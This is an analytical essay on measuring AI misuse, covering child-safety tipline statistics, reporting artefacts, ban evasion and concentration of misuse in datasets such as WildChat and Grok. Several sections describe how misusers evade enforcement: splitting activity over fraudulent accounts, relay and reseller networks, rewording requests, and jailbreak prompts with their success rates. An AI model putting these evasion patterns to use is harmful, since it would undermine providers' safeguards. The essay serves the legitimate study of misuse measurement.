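The order in which cases appear would only partly help to distinguish a batch of reports from a superspreading event, because both produce the same one-day spike. A procedure like that of Craddock and colleagues would probably confuse the two.

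A single report about misuse of an AI model can cover several pieces of content. In the first half of 2024, OpenAI sent 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content, an average of 3.4 per report, to the national tipline for child sexual exploitation in the United States, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. An analyst who counted each piece as a separate event would see strong concentration even if every user behind the reports were equally likely to misuse the model.

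A year later, OpenAI sent 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces of content. The number of reports had grown 79-fold and the number of pieces 23-fold, so misuse appeared to grow much faster when measured by reports. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled in a year. The two totals have stayed close since then, at 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. But OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or piece of content, so each report doesn't necessarily cover a separate event.

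### When one detected event leads to the rest

Providers sometimes detect several misuse events at once. After a scanner flags an account, an investigator may search its history and find everything else its owner did. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes a similar practice. When staff find evidence of ongoing abuse, they investigate further and send supplemental reports. Persistent offenders therefore generate extra reports, which count towards the totals above.

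Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model, 900 of them twice each and 100 of them 50 times each. The top tenth then account for 74 percent of all misuse events. If a scanner catches 1 percent of events and the provider reports only those, it can expect to report 18 events from the occasional misusers and 50 from the frequent ones, so the top tenth's share is still 74 percent.

Now suppose catching one event leads the provider to report the account's whole history. An occasional misuser has a 2 percent chance of being caught, and a frequent one has a 39 percent chance. The expected number of reported events becomes 36 from the occasional misusers and about 1,975 from the frequent ones. The top tenth now account for 98 percent of reported events, even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

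Searching histories is sensible enforcement because it finds the people whose removal would prevent the most misuse. But the resulting records can't show how much misuse would remain after those people were removed. In this example, occasional misusers account for 26 percent of all events but only 2 percent of reported ones, so a provider relying on reports would greatly overestimate how much misuse it could prevent by closing the busiest accounts.

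To correct for this, the provider could record which event first led it to each account and analyse those events separately from the ones it found later. Frequent misusers would still be over-represented among the accounts, but the provider could use the scanner's detection rate to estimate by how much.

### The tipline surge that came mostly from one company

OpenAI sends its reports to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs in the United States. US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material there when they become aware of it. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the tipline received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

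Many people took the rise in reports as a measure of misuse. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* said reports rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025, and attributed this to people increasingly using AI to create explicit or fake images of children.

Amazon's AI division made 1.1 million of the reports for 2025 after scanning data collected to train its models. An automatic tool compared the files with a database of known abuse images of real children. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material (carried by The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*). The company had set the tool to flag doubtful matches, so a high percentage were false positives.

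The files that matched were evidence of serious crimes, but not of anyone misusing an Amazon model, so almost none of these 1.1 million reports should be counted as misuse events.

Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explains how the mistake lasted for six months. The tipline's form had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". According to the technical instructions, ticking it meant that a file was believed to be AI-generated, but companies also ticked it for real images in training data and for users who typed a forbidden request. Without further explanation, these reports looked the same.

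Amazon's AI division filed an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 and more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports contained very little data, not even the file or its digital fingerprint. NCMEC also said it had only just learned about the false positives. It was working on a more detailed form, but said that any form depends on what companies choose to enter.

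NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) later published a breakdown. Apart from Amazon's total, the figures are minimums.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material in other training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading files and writing prompts | 30,000 |
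| Users altering or manipulating abuse files with AI, without prompts | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
| Not enough information to tell how AI was involved | 133,000 |

The categories other than Amazon's add up to 330,000, but subtracting Amazon's reports from the total leaves about 400,000. Rounding may account for some of the gap. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists more than 182,000 reports about offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made abuse material. That is about an eighth of the 1.5 million.

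The confusion has continued in EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), which gives a total for the same year close to the figure without Amazon's reports. It attributes the number to Childlight, a child safety institute that also warned that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge.

Without Amazon's reports, the total would still rise sixfold, from 67,000 to about 400,000. The increase could be as much as elevenfold, because Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024 and some or all of them may be among the 67,000. But much of the rest also came from one company, OpenAI. According to figures Pfefferkorn cites, the tipline received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, and 94 percent of them came from Amazon (380,000) and OpenAI (75,000).

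When a few companies file most of the reports, a change at one of them can therefore look like growth in misuse. This problem isn't limited to AI. In 2025, just over 300 companies sent reports to the tipline, and five of them accounted for more than 75 percent of its 21.3 million reports. When one of those five changes how it scans for abuse or files reports, the national total changes even if offenders' behavior doesn't.

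Misuse probably grew as well. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that searches for abuse images online, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). These counts don't depend on Amazon's scanning or the American form, but they do depend on how hard the foundation searches.

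### A new law and different countries

Changes in the law can also raise report counts. In May 2024, the REPORT Act began requiring American platforms to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Platforms sent 8,480 reports of trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise directly to the law and says the new figures reflect the scale of the crime more realistically. If so, much of the 12-fold increase came from a higher detection probability.

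The law applied to the same companies everywhere, but the change in reports varied widely between countries. According to NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights*, trafficking reports from the first half of 2024 to the second rose by 7,900 percent for Vietnam, 1,186 percent for the Philippines, 567 percent for Brazil and 22 percent for the United States, and fell by 33 percent for South Korea. NCMEC chose these countries as notable examples and doesn't offer a definite explanation for the differences.

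Such differences make a method that compares growth between places unreliable. In the earlier example, a common shock of 10 percent hid the difference between equal and unequal misusers in large markets. Here, one country's count rose 80-fold and another's fell by a third within a year. Studying small markets would help little with shocks of this size, because differences in reporting would outweigh anything that individual offenders did.

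Reports of abuse images, which make up most of the tipline's work, instead fell by 24 percent between the two halves of 2024. NCMEC points to Meta's adoption of end-to-end encryption, which hides messages from the platform, and to "bundling", in which a company combines related incidents in one report. Yet reports rose by 230 percent for Kazakhstan and fell by 54 percent for the Philippines.

An analyst could try to remove these effects by comparing only reports from the same company, made with the same scanner and under the same law. That would leave fewer reports. The growth method also needs the location of every report, and many could not be assigned to a country. In 2025, more than 10 percent of industry reports didn't contain enough information for NCMEC to determine where the offence took place. For 12 companies, more than half of the reports had this problem. The 12 included Amazon's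 AI division, the chatbot company Character Technologies, the image-generation company Invoke AI and xAI.

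## How misusers' reactions change the counts

Even if a company uses the same scanner all year, its misuse counts can rise or fall because misusers react to enforcement. Someone who loses an account can open another, use the model less, word requests differently or move to another company's model. The growth method assumes misusers' behaviour is stable during the period studied, so any of these reactions can distort its results.

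Enforcement against misuse falls mostly on the most active users, who matter most to any estimate of concentration, and these users can change how often they appear in the records. People react to epidemics too, for instance by seeing fewer people when officials ask them to or impose a lockdown. But those measures affect everyone in a place, and an infected person can't appear as 20 cases in the count.

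### One actor behind many accounts

Suppose 100 actors commit 1,000 acts of misuse in a month. Ten of them commit 80 each, 20 commit three each and 70 commit two each, so the busiest tenth of actors commit 80 percent of the misuse. If each actor has one account, 80 percent of the misuse also comes from the busiest tenth of accounts.

Now suppose each of the ten spreads the same activity evenly over 20 accounts. There are then 290 accounts, and the busiest 200 have four events each. The busiest tenth, 29 accounts, produce 116 events, or about 12 percent, although a tenth of the actors still cause 80 percent. To stop those ten people, the provider would have to close 200 accounts that look only slightly busier than the rest. Even if each of the ten used three accounts instead of 20, the busiest tenth's share would drop to 32 percent.

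OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who developed malware through a small number of ChatGPT accounts, working on the same code across conversations. It also describes a separate case in which Korean-language users limited each account to one narrow task, such as converting browser extensions, so each account showed only part of the work.

Companies can do this on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. They were collecting answers to train their own models, which Anthropic forbids. One of them, MiniMax, accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, about four-fifths of the total. A table of accounts would show thousands of misusers averaging roughly 700 exchanges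 each, even though only three organisations were involved.

A large organisation can also have very few accounts with a particular provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a single ChatGPT account that the company banned. It belonged to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on covert influence campaigns. The reports implied that the campaigns involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts, though OpenAI could not verify all of the user's claims.

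The same user described colleagues filing thousands of abuse reports against a Chinese dissident's posts on X. If people did this to someone who uses an AI model in public, as Grok's users do, an innocent person could have the most reports of any user.

### What totals can still show

Splitting activity between accounts doesn't change the total number of misuse events. A method that uses only totals therefore gives the same result whether each actor has one account or 20, which is an advantage over ranking accounts.

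Suppose many markets resemble the example above, and misusers turn up in them independently. The variance of the markets' totals divided by their mean is then about 64, however many accounts the busiest actors have. Calculating the same ratio from account records, with each account treated as a person, would give 64 before the split and less than 4 after it. A large gap between the two ratios would suggest that some accounts belong to the same actor, but it wouldn't prove this, because a common shock that makes the expected number of misusers vary by 25 percent between markets would also add about 62 to the ratio from totals.

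The advantage disappears if an actor's accounts appear in different markets. If each of the ten busiest actors spread their 80 events over 20 markets, each market would have only four events from each actor, and the ratio from totals would also fall below 4. Reported totals can also drop after a split if the scanner mainly catches busy accounts. When people misuse a model at steady, independent rates, a single market's totals contain no information about concentration, whether or not actors split their accounts.

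Coordinated timing, however, does change the variance of totals. OpenAI saw many of the Korean-language accounts become active within the same short periods, and Anthropic found synchronised traffic across the accounts that the AI company DeepSeek was using. In the example, if each of the ten busiest actors uses all 20 accounts at once, for one event per account, at four random times in the month, the variance of a market's daily total is about 16 times its mean. The variance would equal the mean if every event happened independently.

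These bursts affect the growth formula the same way reports filed in batches do, so the formula would indicate strong concentration whether each burst came from one actor or 20 strangers.

### Many people behind one account

Resold access causes the opposite problem, because a single account may serve many people. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). (An API lets software send requests to a model.) *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in Beijing who forward customers' requests to Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad.

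Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* that the security company Team Cymru found more than 80,000 servers that relay requests from users in China to American models. Each relay pools accounts and sells access to them, and the model provider sees only the relay. In one cluster, more than 4,000 internet addresses connected to 304 relays, an average of about 13 per relay. This average isn't the number of people per account, because one person can have several addresses and one relay can use several accounts.

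Much of this traffic may be ordinary work that breaks the rules only because of where the user is. Anyone studying fraud or hacking would need to separate that work from harmful requests, or the count would mostly measure demand for a product that is unavailable in China.

Suppose 100 actors commit ten misuse events each, and 50 of them buy access through one reseller's account. That account has 500 events, so the busiest tenth of the 51 accounts have 54 percent of all events, although any tenth of the actors cause only 10 percent. The 50 customers could soon return after the reseller's account is closed, even if misuse appears to halve at first, because Anthropic found that when it banned an account in such a network, a new one took its place. Shutting down the reseller's whole business would reduce misuse more, at least until the customers found another seller.

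One network that Anthropic investigated ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests from the AI companies with those of unrelated customers. In such a network, each account can serve many people, and each person's requests can pass through many accounts. If a reseller spread the 1,000 events of the original, very unequal population evenly over 50 accounts, each account would have 20. The busiest tenth of accounts would then have 10 percent of the events, and the records would not show that ten people caused 80 percent of them.

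Relays hide where their customers are, so the provider's totals for each country might be wrong, even though its overall total would still be right. A comparison of growth between countries could therefore assign much of the misuse to the wrong ones.

### Slowing down, rewording and moving elsewhere

The table uses the earlier example of 100 actors who commit 1,000 events and shows how the counts change when the ten busiest react in different ways. It assumes that the provider detects every event on its own model unless the actors' new wording hides it.

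| Reaction of the ten busiest actors | Events the provider counts | Share held by busiest tenth of accounts | Actual events on all models | Share caused by busiest tenth of actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80% | 1,000 | 80% |
| Spread activity over 20 accounts each | 1,000 | 12% | 1,000 | 80% |
| Commit 20 events each instead of 80 | 400 | 50% | 400 | 50% |
| Move 60 of their 80 events to another model | 400 | 50% | 1,000 | 80% |
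| Change wording, which hides half their events | 600 | 67% | 1,000 | 80% |

The provider's records look the same whether the ten actors misuse AI less or move most of their misuse to a competitor. In both cases, its count falls by 60 percent and misuse appears less concentrated. If the actors change their wording, the count falls by 40 percent, which also looks like a success even though nobody has stopped misusing AI. Splitting accounts changes how concentrated misuse appears but doesn't affect growth.

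OpenAI found that scammers, probably in Cambodia, had asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text. Many people take these dashes as a sign of AI writing, so recipients of the messages would have had one less reason to suspect AI. OpenAI could still see the request, so its own scanners could detect as much misuse as before while reports from the public fell.

OpenAI has also seen actors return or use other models. In October 2024 it exposed a Russian influence operation called Stop News, and a year later it reported banning more accounts working for the same operation. These accounts made far fewer images than the earlier ones and used ChatGPT to write video prompts that appeared to be meant for other companies' models. OpenAI also linked an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

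A refusal, like a ban, can leave later misuse out of a provider's records. In October 2025, the user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. Later that month, the user asked it to edit a progress report that was clearly about the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Its records could therefore include the refused request and the later editing, but not the work in between.

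Misusers can also switch between one company's models. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours. Separate counts for each model would have shown misuse falling sharply on the old version and starting suddenly on the new one, even though there were no new misusers.

### How often removed users return

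The nearest evidence of what people do after a ban comes from research on other online platforms. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) began with 18,707 groups of Wikipedia accounts, each group belonging to one person or organisation. They looked for cases where moderators banned an account, its owner opened a new one, and moderators banned that one too. Taking only the first such case in each group gave 8,551 pairs of accounts.

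Half of these people came back within 4 days and 20 hours, although some waited months or years. Their new accounts lasted a median of 3.5 days and made six edits, compared with 18 days and 15 edits for the original accounts, but 32 percent of the new accounts lasted longer than the ones they replaced. Many people returned repeatedly, and the groups contained 32,661 such pairs, nearly four for each group in the analysis.

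The study can't show what share of banned users return, because it includes only people whom moderators caught a second time. For the same reason, it probably makes new accounts look shorter-lived than they are. Niverthi and colleagues cite figures from Reddit suggesting that moderators there identify only 10 percent of people who evade bans.

The people who returned to Wikipedia after being banned had been unusually persistent from the start. Other banned accounts had a median of four hours of activity and three edits. If AI misusers behave similarly, bans will permanently remove many occasional misusers but fewer of the most committed ones. Misuse would then become more concentrated in a few actors, but it would look more evenly spread because the committed misusers would use extra accounts.

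Banned actors who return can also make misuse appear to grow rapidly. In the example, the ten busiest actors commit about 27 of the 33 misuse events on an average day. If the provider bans all ten at once and they return five days later, the daily count drops to about seven and then jumps fivefold. Someone who started measuring during those five days would see a sharp rise even though no new actors had joined.

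In June 2020, Reddit closed many hateful forums at once but left their users' accounts open. *The Great Ban* (2024) analyzed 16 million comments that 17,000 of these users posted over 14 months. About 16 percent left Reddit, and those who stayed became 6.6 percent less toxic on average. But 5 percent of users increased their toxicity by more than 70 percent.

*Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) studied the same closures using nearly all comments on Reddit, comparing how affected and unaffected users changed. The most active users of the closed forums moved to others and commented more than before, even in the long run, but toxicity did not rise with this activity. If a provider blocks one kind of misuse, its heaviest misusers might likewise stay and do something else, which may or may not be harmful.

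*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) examined two forums, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. The new sites had fewer active users, newcomers and posts, but the average user posted more often, mostly because the people who moved had been more active to begin with. Individually, they posted less after the move. Misuse per account could likewise rise because casual misusers have left, even if no one has become more active.

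However, people may behave worse after moving to another platform. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) compared messages by users of two banned Reddit forums with their later messages on Voat, a less moderated site. For most users, the share of toxic messages rose from about 20 percent to almost 40 percent.

Studies of sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people, show even less overall benefit from removals. In 2025, the United States passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which expanded criminal liability for such images, and the large deepfake site MrDeepfakes closed about a week later. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that activity moved to other sites, with no sign of an overall slowdown. After the website CivitAI banned deepfakes of real people, users also moved about 5,000 models for making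 deepfakes to another site, Hugging Face, according to investigations cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025).

*Who, Why, and How* (2026), a study of Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed, found that moderating the most serious violations could make people participate less but did not lead them to follow the rules.

None of these figures applies directly to AI models. Opening a Wikipedia account is free, whereas access to an advanced model often costs money, which should discourage some people from returning. But a fraudster who earns money through a model has more reason to return than someone who vandalises Wikipedia.

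### Why an early window gives less protection

Pozderac and Skinner limited the effect of behavioural change by using only the first 14 days of each county's outbreak. This works best if people take time to react. But an AI provider usually has filters and bans in place when it releases a model, so there may be no early period without enforcement.

Many misusers also have experience with earlier models, and some may react before a new rule takes effect. Activity on one of the deepfake sites surged as early as March 2025, before the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed and MrDeepfakes closed. The researchers thought users might have been following the policy debate and choosing new sites in advance.

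Fourteen days is also long enough for someone to lose an account, return and lose the next one, judging by the typical times on Wikipedia. A window of two or three days would exclude most of these returns, but it would contain few events. Many of those events might come from actors who had switched from an older model, as MiniMax did within a day.

Enforcement that reaches markets at different times also adds a common shock. Suppose a provider has acted in half of its markets, and the ten busiest actors in each of those have cut their activity from 80 events each to 20. Expected totals are then 400 events in those markets and 1,000 in the rest. This difference alone adds about 129 to the variance-to-mean ratio, twice the 64 that unequal activity produced before anyone reacted.

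A new kind of misuse more closely resembles the start of an epidemic before the provider begins to restrict it. In the Grok case, eight days passed between the surge on 31 December and X's first limits on image generation. But providers are likely to act soonest where misuse grows fastest, so the fastest-growing cases would have the fewest days of data before restrictions begin. Excluding those cases for having too little data would remove the fast starts that contribute most to the variance, and make misuse look less concentrated than it is.

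## What account-level records show

Providers can count how often each account misuses a model, but outsiders must mostly rely on research datasets, which identify users less reliably. In the best of these datasets, a few people cause far more misuse than chance would explain, though people who appear only once also cause a large share of the misuse.

### Toxic messages and jailbreaks in WildChat

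*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers offered two free chatbots to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. Nobody needed an account, so the main clue to a user's identity is a hashed internet address, a code that hides the address but is the same each time that address appears. The collection contains 204,736 hashed addresses.

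At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.46 percent of users' messages as toxic. Only 3.73 percent were flagged by both, although manual checks suggested that most of the messages flagged by just one were toxic too. According to OpenAI's classifier, 89 percent of the toxic messages were sexual. Zhao and colleagues don't break down the flagged messages by user, so they could have come from a few thousand people or from most of the users.

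The rate also depends on whose conversations are in the collection. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations with five chatbots that people had shared through public links. OpenAI's classifier flagged 2.9 percent of the user messages there and 6.05 percent in WildChat. People probably avoid sharing their worst requests, while a free chatbot without accounts, like WildChat's, may attract users who want to make them. ShareChat has user counts for only one of its five chatbots, so it can't show how concentrated toxic messages are among users across all five.

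WildChat has more detail on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving answers its developer forbids. Zhao and colleagues counted how often the seven most prominent ones appeared and how many users sent them. In the last column, a prompt counts as successful if either classifier flags the chatbot's reply.

| Prompt | Occurrences | Users | Occurrences per user | Success rate |
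|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| B | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| C | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| D | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| E | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| F | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| G | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

On average, people who used these prompts used them repeatedly, but the averages don't show how much use varied from person to person. The 56 users of prompt E might each have sent it seven or eight times, or 55 of them might have sent it once and one might have sent it 353 times.

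The two prompts that worked least often, B and F, were also used the fewest times per user. Success may have encouraged people to continue, or persistent people may have searched until they found a prompt that worked. Many of the jailbreak prompts in WildChat are exact copies of texts circulating online, so whoever spread them may not appear in the logs.

### The heaviest users of AI fiction

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) measures concentration among WildChat users, but for fiction rather than misuse. The researchers used a language model to identify requests for fiction in 195,271 of 573,453 English conversations, or 34 percent. Just 2 percent of the users who requested fiction produced more than 80 percent of these conversations. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, fiction's share of the total fell from 34 to 7.1 percent.

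Using a model to write fiction, even hundreds of times, is not misuse. But 35 percent of the fiction conversations carry WildChat's toxic label, so the top 2 percent of users may also account for many of the toxic conversations. In the published figures, 67,744 fiction conversations were toxic, and the other 98 percent of users produced fewer than 39,100 fiction conversations in total. Even if all of those were toxic, the top 2 percent must have produced at least 28,600 toxic ones, or 42 percent of the total.

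This shows that toxic labels are strongly concentrated, but they are a weak proxy for misuse. A violent scene in a thriller may get the label, while a polite request for a convincing scam email may not. A conversation also counts as toxic if any one message in it does, so longer conversations have more chances to get the label.

### Whether an address is a person

Gupta and colleagues' result also depends on how they identified users. Someone who chats at home and in a café may appear under two IP addresses. The researchers therefore merged addresses in the same state or region if the prompts sent from them were very similar, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), another study of WildChat, also links conversations that seem to come from one person at several addresses.

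Merging by similar prompts is risky for a study of misuse. Gupta and colleagues warn that it can wrongly combine people who use the same template. Jailbreak prompts copied from the internet are templates, so two strangers in Texas who paste the same one could be counted as one very active misuser.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, examined a later version of WildChat with about 3.2 million conversations. By contrast, they removed busy addresses, because one address can serve a whole office or university. They excluded any address with more than 161 conversations, or with more than three countries, states or languages. This removed 0.17 percent of addresses but 21 percent of conversations.

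Most of the heaviest fiction users would fail that test. They make up 2% of the 10,082 users, or about 200 users, and averaged more than 770 conversations each. Some do look like individuals, including one who revised the same time-travel story in more than 30 conversations. Gupta and colleagues' approach could count a shared network as one very active person, while Hicke and Tomlinson's removes the very active people a study of concentration needs to find.

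Automated traffic can also make a few projects look like many new users when an analyst measures growth. In the later version of WildChat, 39 percent of conversations begin with a long block of text that at least 99 others share, which suggests that programs sent many of them. A single template accounts for 200,698 conversations. Such traffic caused huge spikes in both daily conversations and the number of addresses, mostly after September 2024.

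Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat's users are unusual, in that their requests most resembled those of the most active users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. So even a perfect count of misuse per person in WildChat might not apply to an ordinary commercial chatbot.

### How much concentration comes from chance

Even with perfect identification, misuse looks concentrated when it is rare. Suppose 1,000 users are equally inclined to misuse a model and commit 200 acts between them. The probability that a particular user commits none of the 200 is

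(1 − 1/1,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 18 percent of the users commit all the acts, although they are no more inclined to misuse the model than the rest. Some of them happen to commit two or three acts, so the top 10 percent of all users commit about 59 percent of the total. This concentration decreases as acts become more common.

| Average acts per user | Users with at least one act | Share of acts from the top 10% of users |
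|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 59% |
| 2 | 86% | 24% |
| 20 | 100% | 14% |

Chance therefore explains almost none of the concentration among the fiction users, who averaged 19 conversations each. If all of them had been equally keen, the top 2 percent would have produced about 3 percent of the conversations, but they produced more than 80 percent.

Criminologists have had the same problem with maps of crime. In 2014, David Weisburd proposed a "law of crime concentration": that a small and very similar share of streets accounts for much of the crime in different cities. *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration* (Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar, 2020) builds on work showing that part of this pattern can arise because there are few crimes and many streets.

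*Measuring Marginal Crime Concentration* (2021) addresses this problem by comparing the actual distribution of crime with the one that chance would produce. To do the same for an AI model, an analyst would assign each recorded act of misuse to a random user and calculate the share assigned to the top 10 percent of users. The analyst would repeat this many times and subtract the average share from the real one. If the top tenth of the 1,000 users had committed 75 percent of the 200 acts, subtracting the 59 percent expected by chance would leave 16 percentage points.

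Acts that occur together should be assigned to the same user in this exercise. If one conversation contains ten flagged messages, assigning them separately would spread them over up to ten users and make the share expected by chance too low.

The remaining 16 points are evidence that users differ, but they don't measure how much. With 200 acts and 1,000 users, the remainder could not exceed 41 points, even if one person committed every act. With 20 acts per user, it could reach 86 points. The remainder is therefore a poor way to compare two models with different amounts of misuse.

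Subtracting chance from the variance avoids this. If m is the average number of acts per user, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues' formula for the variance can be rearranged to give

k = m² / (variance − m)

If the 1,000 users' counts have a variance of 0.6, then k is 0.2²/(0.6 − 0.2), or 0.1. This k doesn't depend on how common misuse is, but estimating it from so few acts is unreliable. A single user who committed 20 of the 200 acts would bring k down to about 0.1 even if the other 999 were all alike.

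### Grok users after subtracting chance

Fontana and colleagues provide the best figures for trying this on real misuse, because they checked individual cases and could see which X account made each request. Of the 19,998 users in the sample who asked Grok for an image of any kind, 839 accounted for the 1,526 cases of sexualised images.

There are two ways to calculate what chance would produce. The first assumes that all 19,998 users were equally inclined to make such requests. The second assumes this only of the users willing to make them. Under the second assumption, there would have to be about 1,135 willing users, 296 of whom happened to have no case in the sample.

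| | Actual | All image users equally inclined | All misusers equally inclined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with at least one case | 839 | 1,469 | 839 |
| Users with two or more cases | 170 | 55 | 441 |
| Share of cases from the nine most active | 20% | 1% | 3% |

The first comparison mainly confirms that most people who use Grok for images don't want this kind of image. The second is better evidence on whether a few misusers cause most of the misuse. By chance, many people would have had two or three cases each, but most misusers had one and a few had dozens.

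The published totals also show that the most active tenth of the 839 users (84 people) must have accounted for between 39 and 45 percent of cases. If all misusers had been equally inclined to misuse the model, the top tenth would have accounted for about 21 percent. Misuse was therefore clearly concentrated, but people outside the top tenth still caused more than half of it.

These counts don't fit the usual model of unequal rates either. Under Lloyd-Smith's negative binomial distribution, if people with at least one case average 1.8 cases each, as here, at most 61 percent of them can have exactly one, whatever the value of k. The actual figure was 80 percent. A mixture of many occasional users and a few very persistent ones would fit better. An analyst who applied Pozderac and Skinner's gamma formula to these users could get the top share badly wrong.

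Fontana and colleagues conclude that restricting repeat users could reduce the problem but not eliminate it. As a rough estimate from their numbers, X would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45 percent, if it had banned every user immediately after their first case and nobody had returned. Banning only the nine most active users after their first case would have prevented 300, or 20 percent. The true figures could be higher, because the sample missed many conversations and some users with one recorded case probably had others.

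The count of cases is also uncertain. A language model flagged 2,643 conversations, and one person reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526. The researchers used a single reviewer so that fewer people had to see the images. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so some of these may have been consensual.

Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Bing Copilot users, whom Microsoft could identify by logins and cookies. People who went on to use the chatbot most often already wrote more complex messages and asked for different things in their early conversations, and individuals changed little over time. The study covered ordinary use, but if misuse works the same way, persistent misusers may differ from the start rather than become persistent gradually, and a provider might recognise some of them early.

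### Heavy misuse and heavy use

Someone may misuse a model often simply because they use it often. Paid requests on Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, can be used to compare misuse with overall use. For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 "bounties", in which users offer a reward to anyone who makes the image or model they want, and found 323 requests for deepfakes of real people.

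The most active 20 percent of people who requested deepfakes posted about 56 percent of those requests. The share was almost the same on Grok, where the 20 percent of misusers with more than one case had 56 percent of cases. But the top 20 percent also posted 53 percent of all safe-for-work requests, a category that includes most of the deepfakes. Deepfake requests were therefore only slightly more concentrated than ordinary activity on the site.

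Ghosh and colleagues leave out users who requested no deepfakes and don't subtract the concentration that chance alone would produce. The paper doesn't give the number of people who made the 323 requests, but it can't be more than 177, because each of the less active 80 percent made at least one. If they had all been equally inclined to request deepfakes, the top fifth could have made at most about 38 percent of the requests by chance. Their actual share of 56 percent therefore suggests real differences between people, though much smaller ones than the raw figure implies.

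Not all of the 323 requests broke Civitai's rules. The site did not ban bounties for images of real people until August 2024, ten months into the period studied, and 299 of the requests were safe for work. A bounty also costs about five or six dollars on average, which probably discourages people from posting hundreds.

Heavy use also affects which accounts produce the most harmful content on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) classified 688,418 posts and comments there as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and ten accounts wrote 20.5 percent of them. The most prolific account ranked first, with 22,447 harmful posts and comments. Only 35 percent of its output was harmful, compared with 63 to 65 percent for each of the next six accounts.

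These comparisons can't show how concentrated people's misuse of a chatbot is. Concentration is also not unique to AI. Eck, Lee and colleagues (2017) note in *Compared to what?* that more than 44 studies have found crime concentrated in a few places. They add that crime is also concentrated among offenders and victims, and that many physical and biological phenomena are concentrated too. A provider should therefore expect some concentration of misuse, and has to find out whether misuse is concentrated enough for closing accounts to work.

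### What providers publish

Providers' public statistics don't show whether a few users cause most misuse. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. It doesn't say how many violations came from these accounts, or how many had more than one.

The bans also cover much more than harmful use, such as breaking Anthropic's terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported region. If 570 networks were each the size of the one with 20,000 fraudulent accounts, they would make up all 11.4 million bans. Some bans were mistakes, since Anthropic reversed about 42,000 on appeal in the first half of 2026, up from 1,700 in the previous six months.

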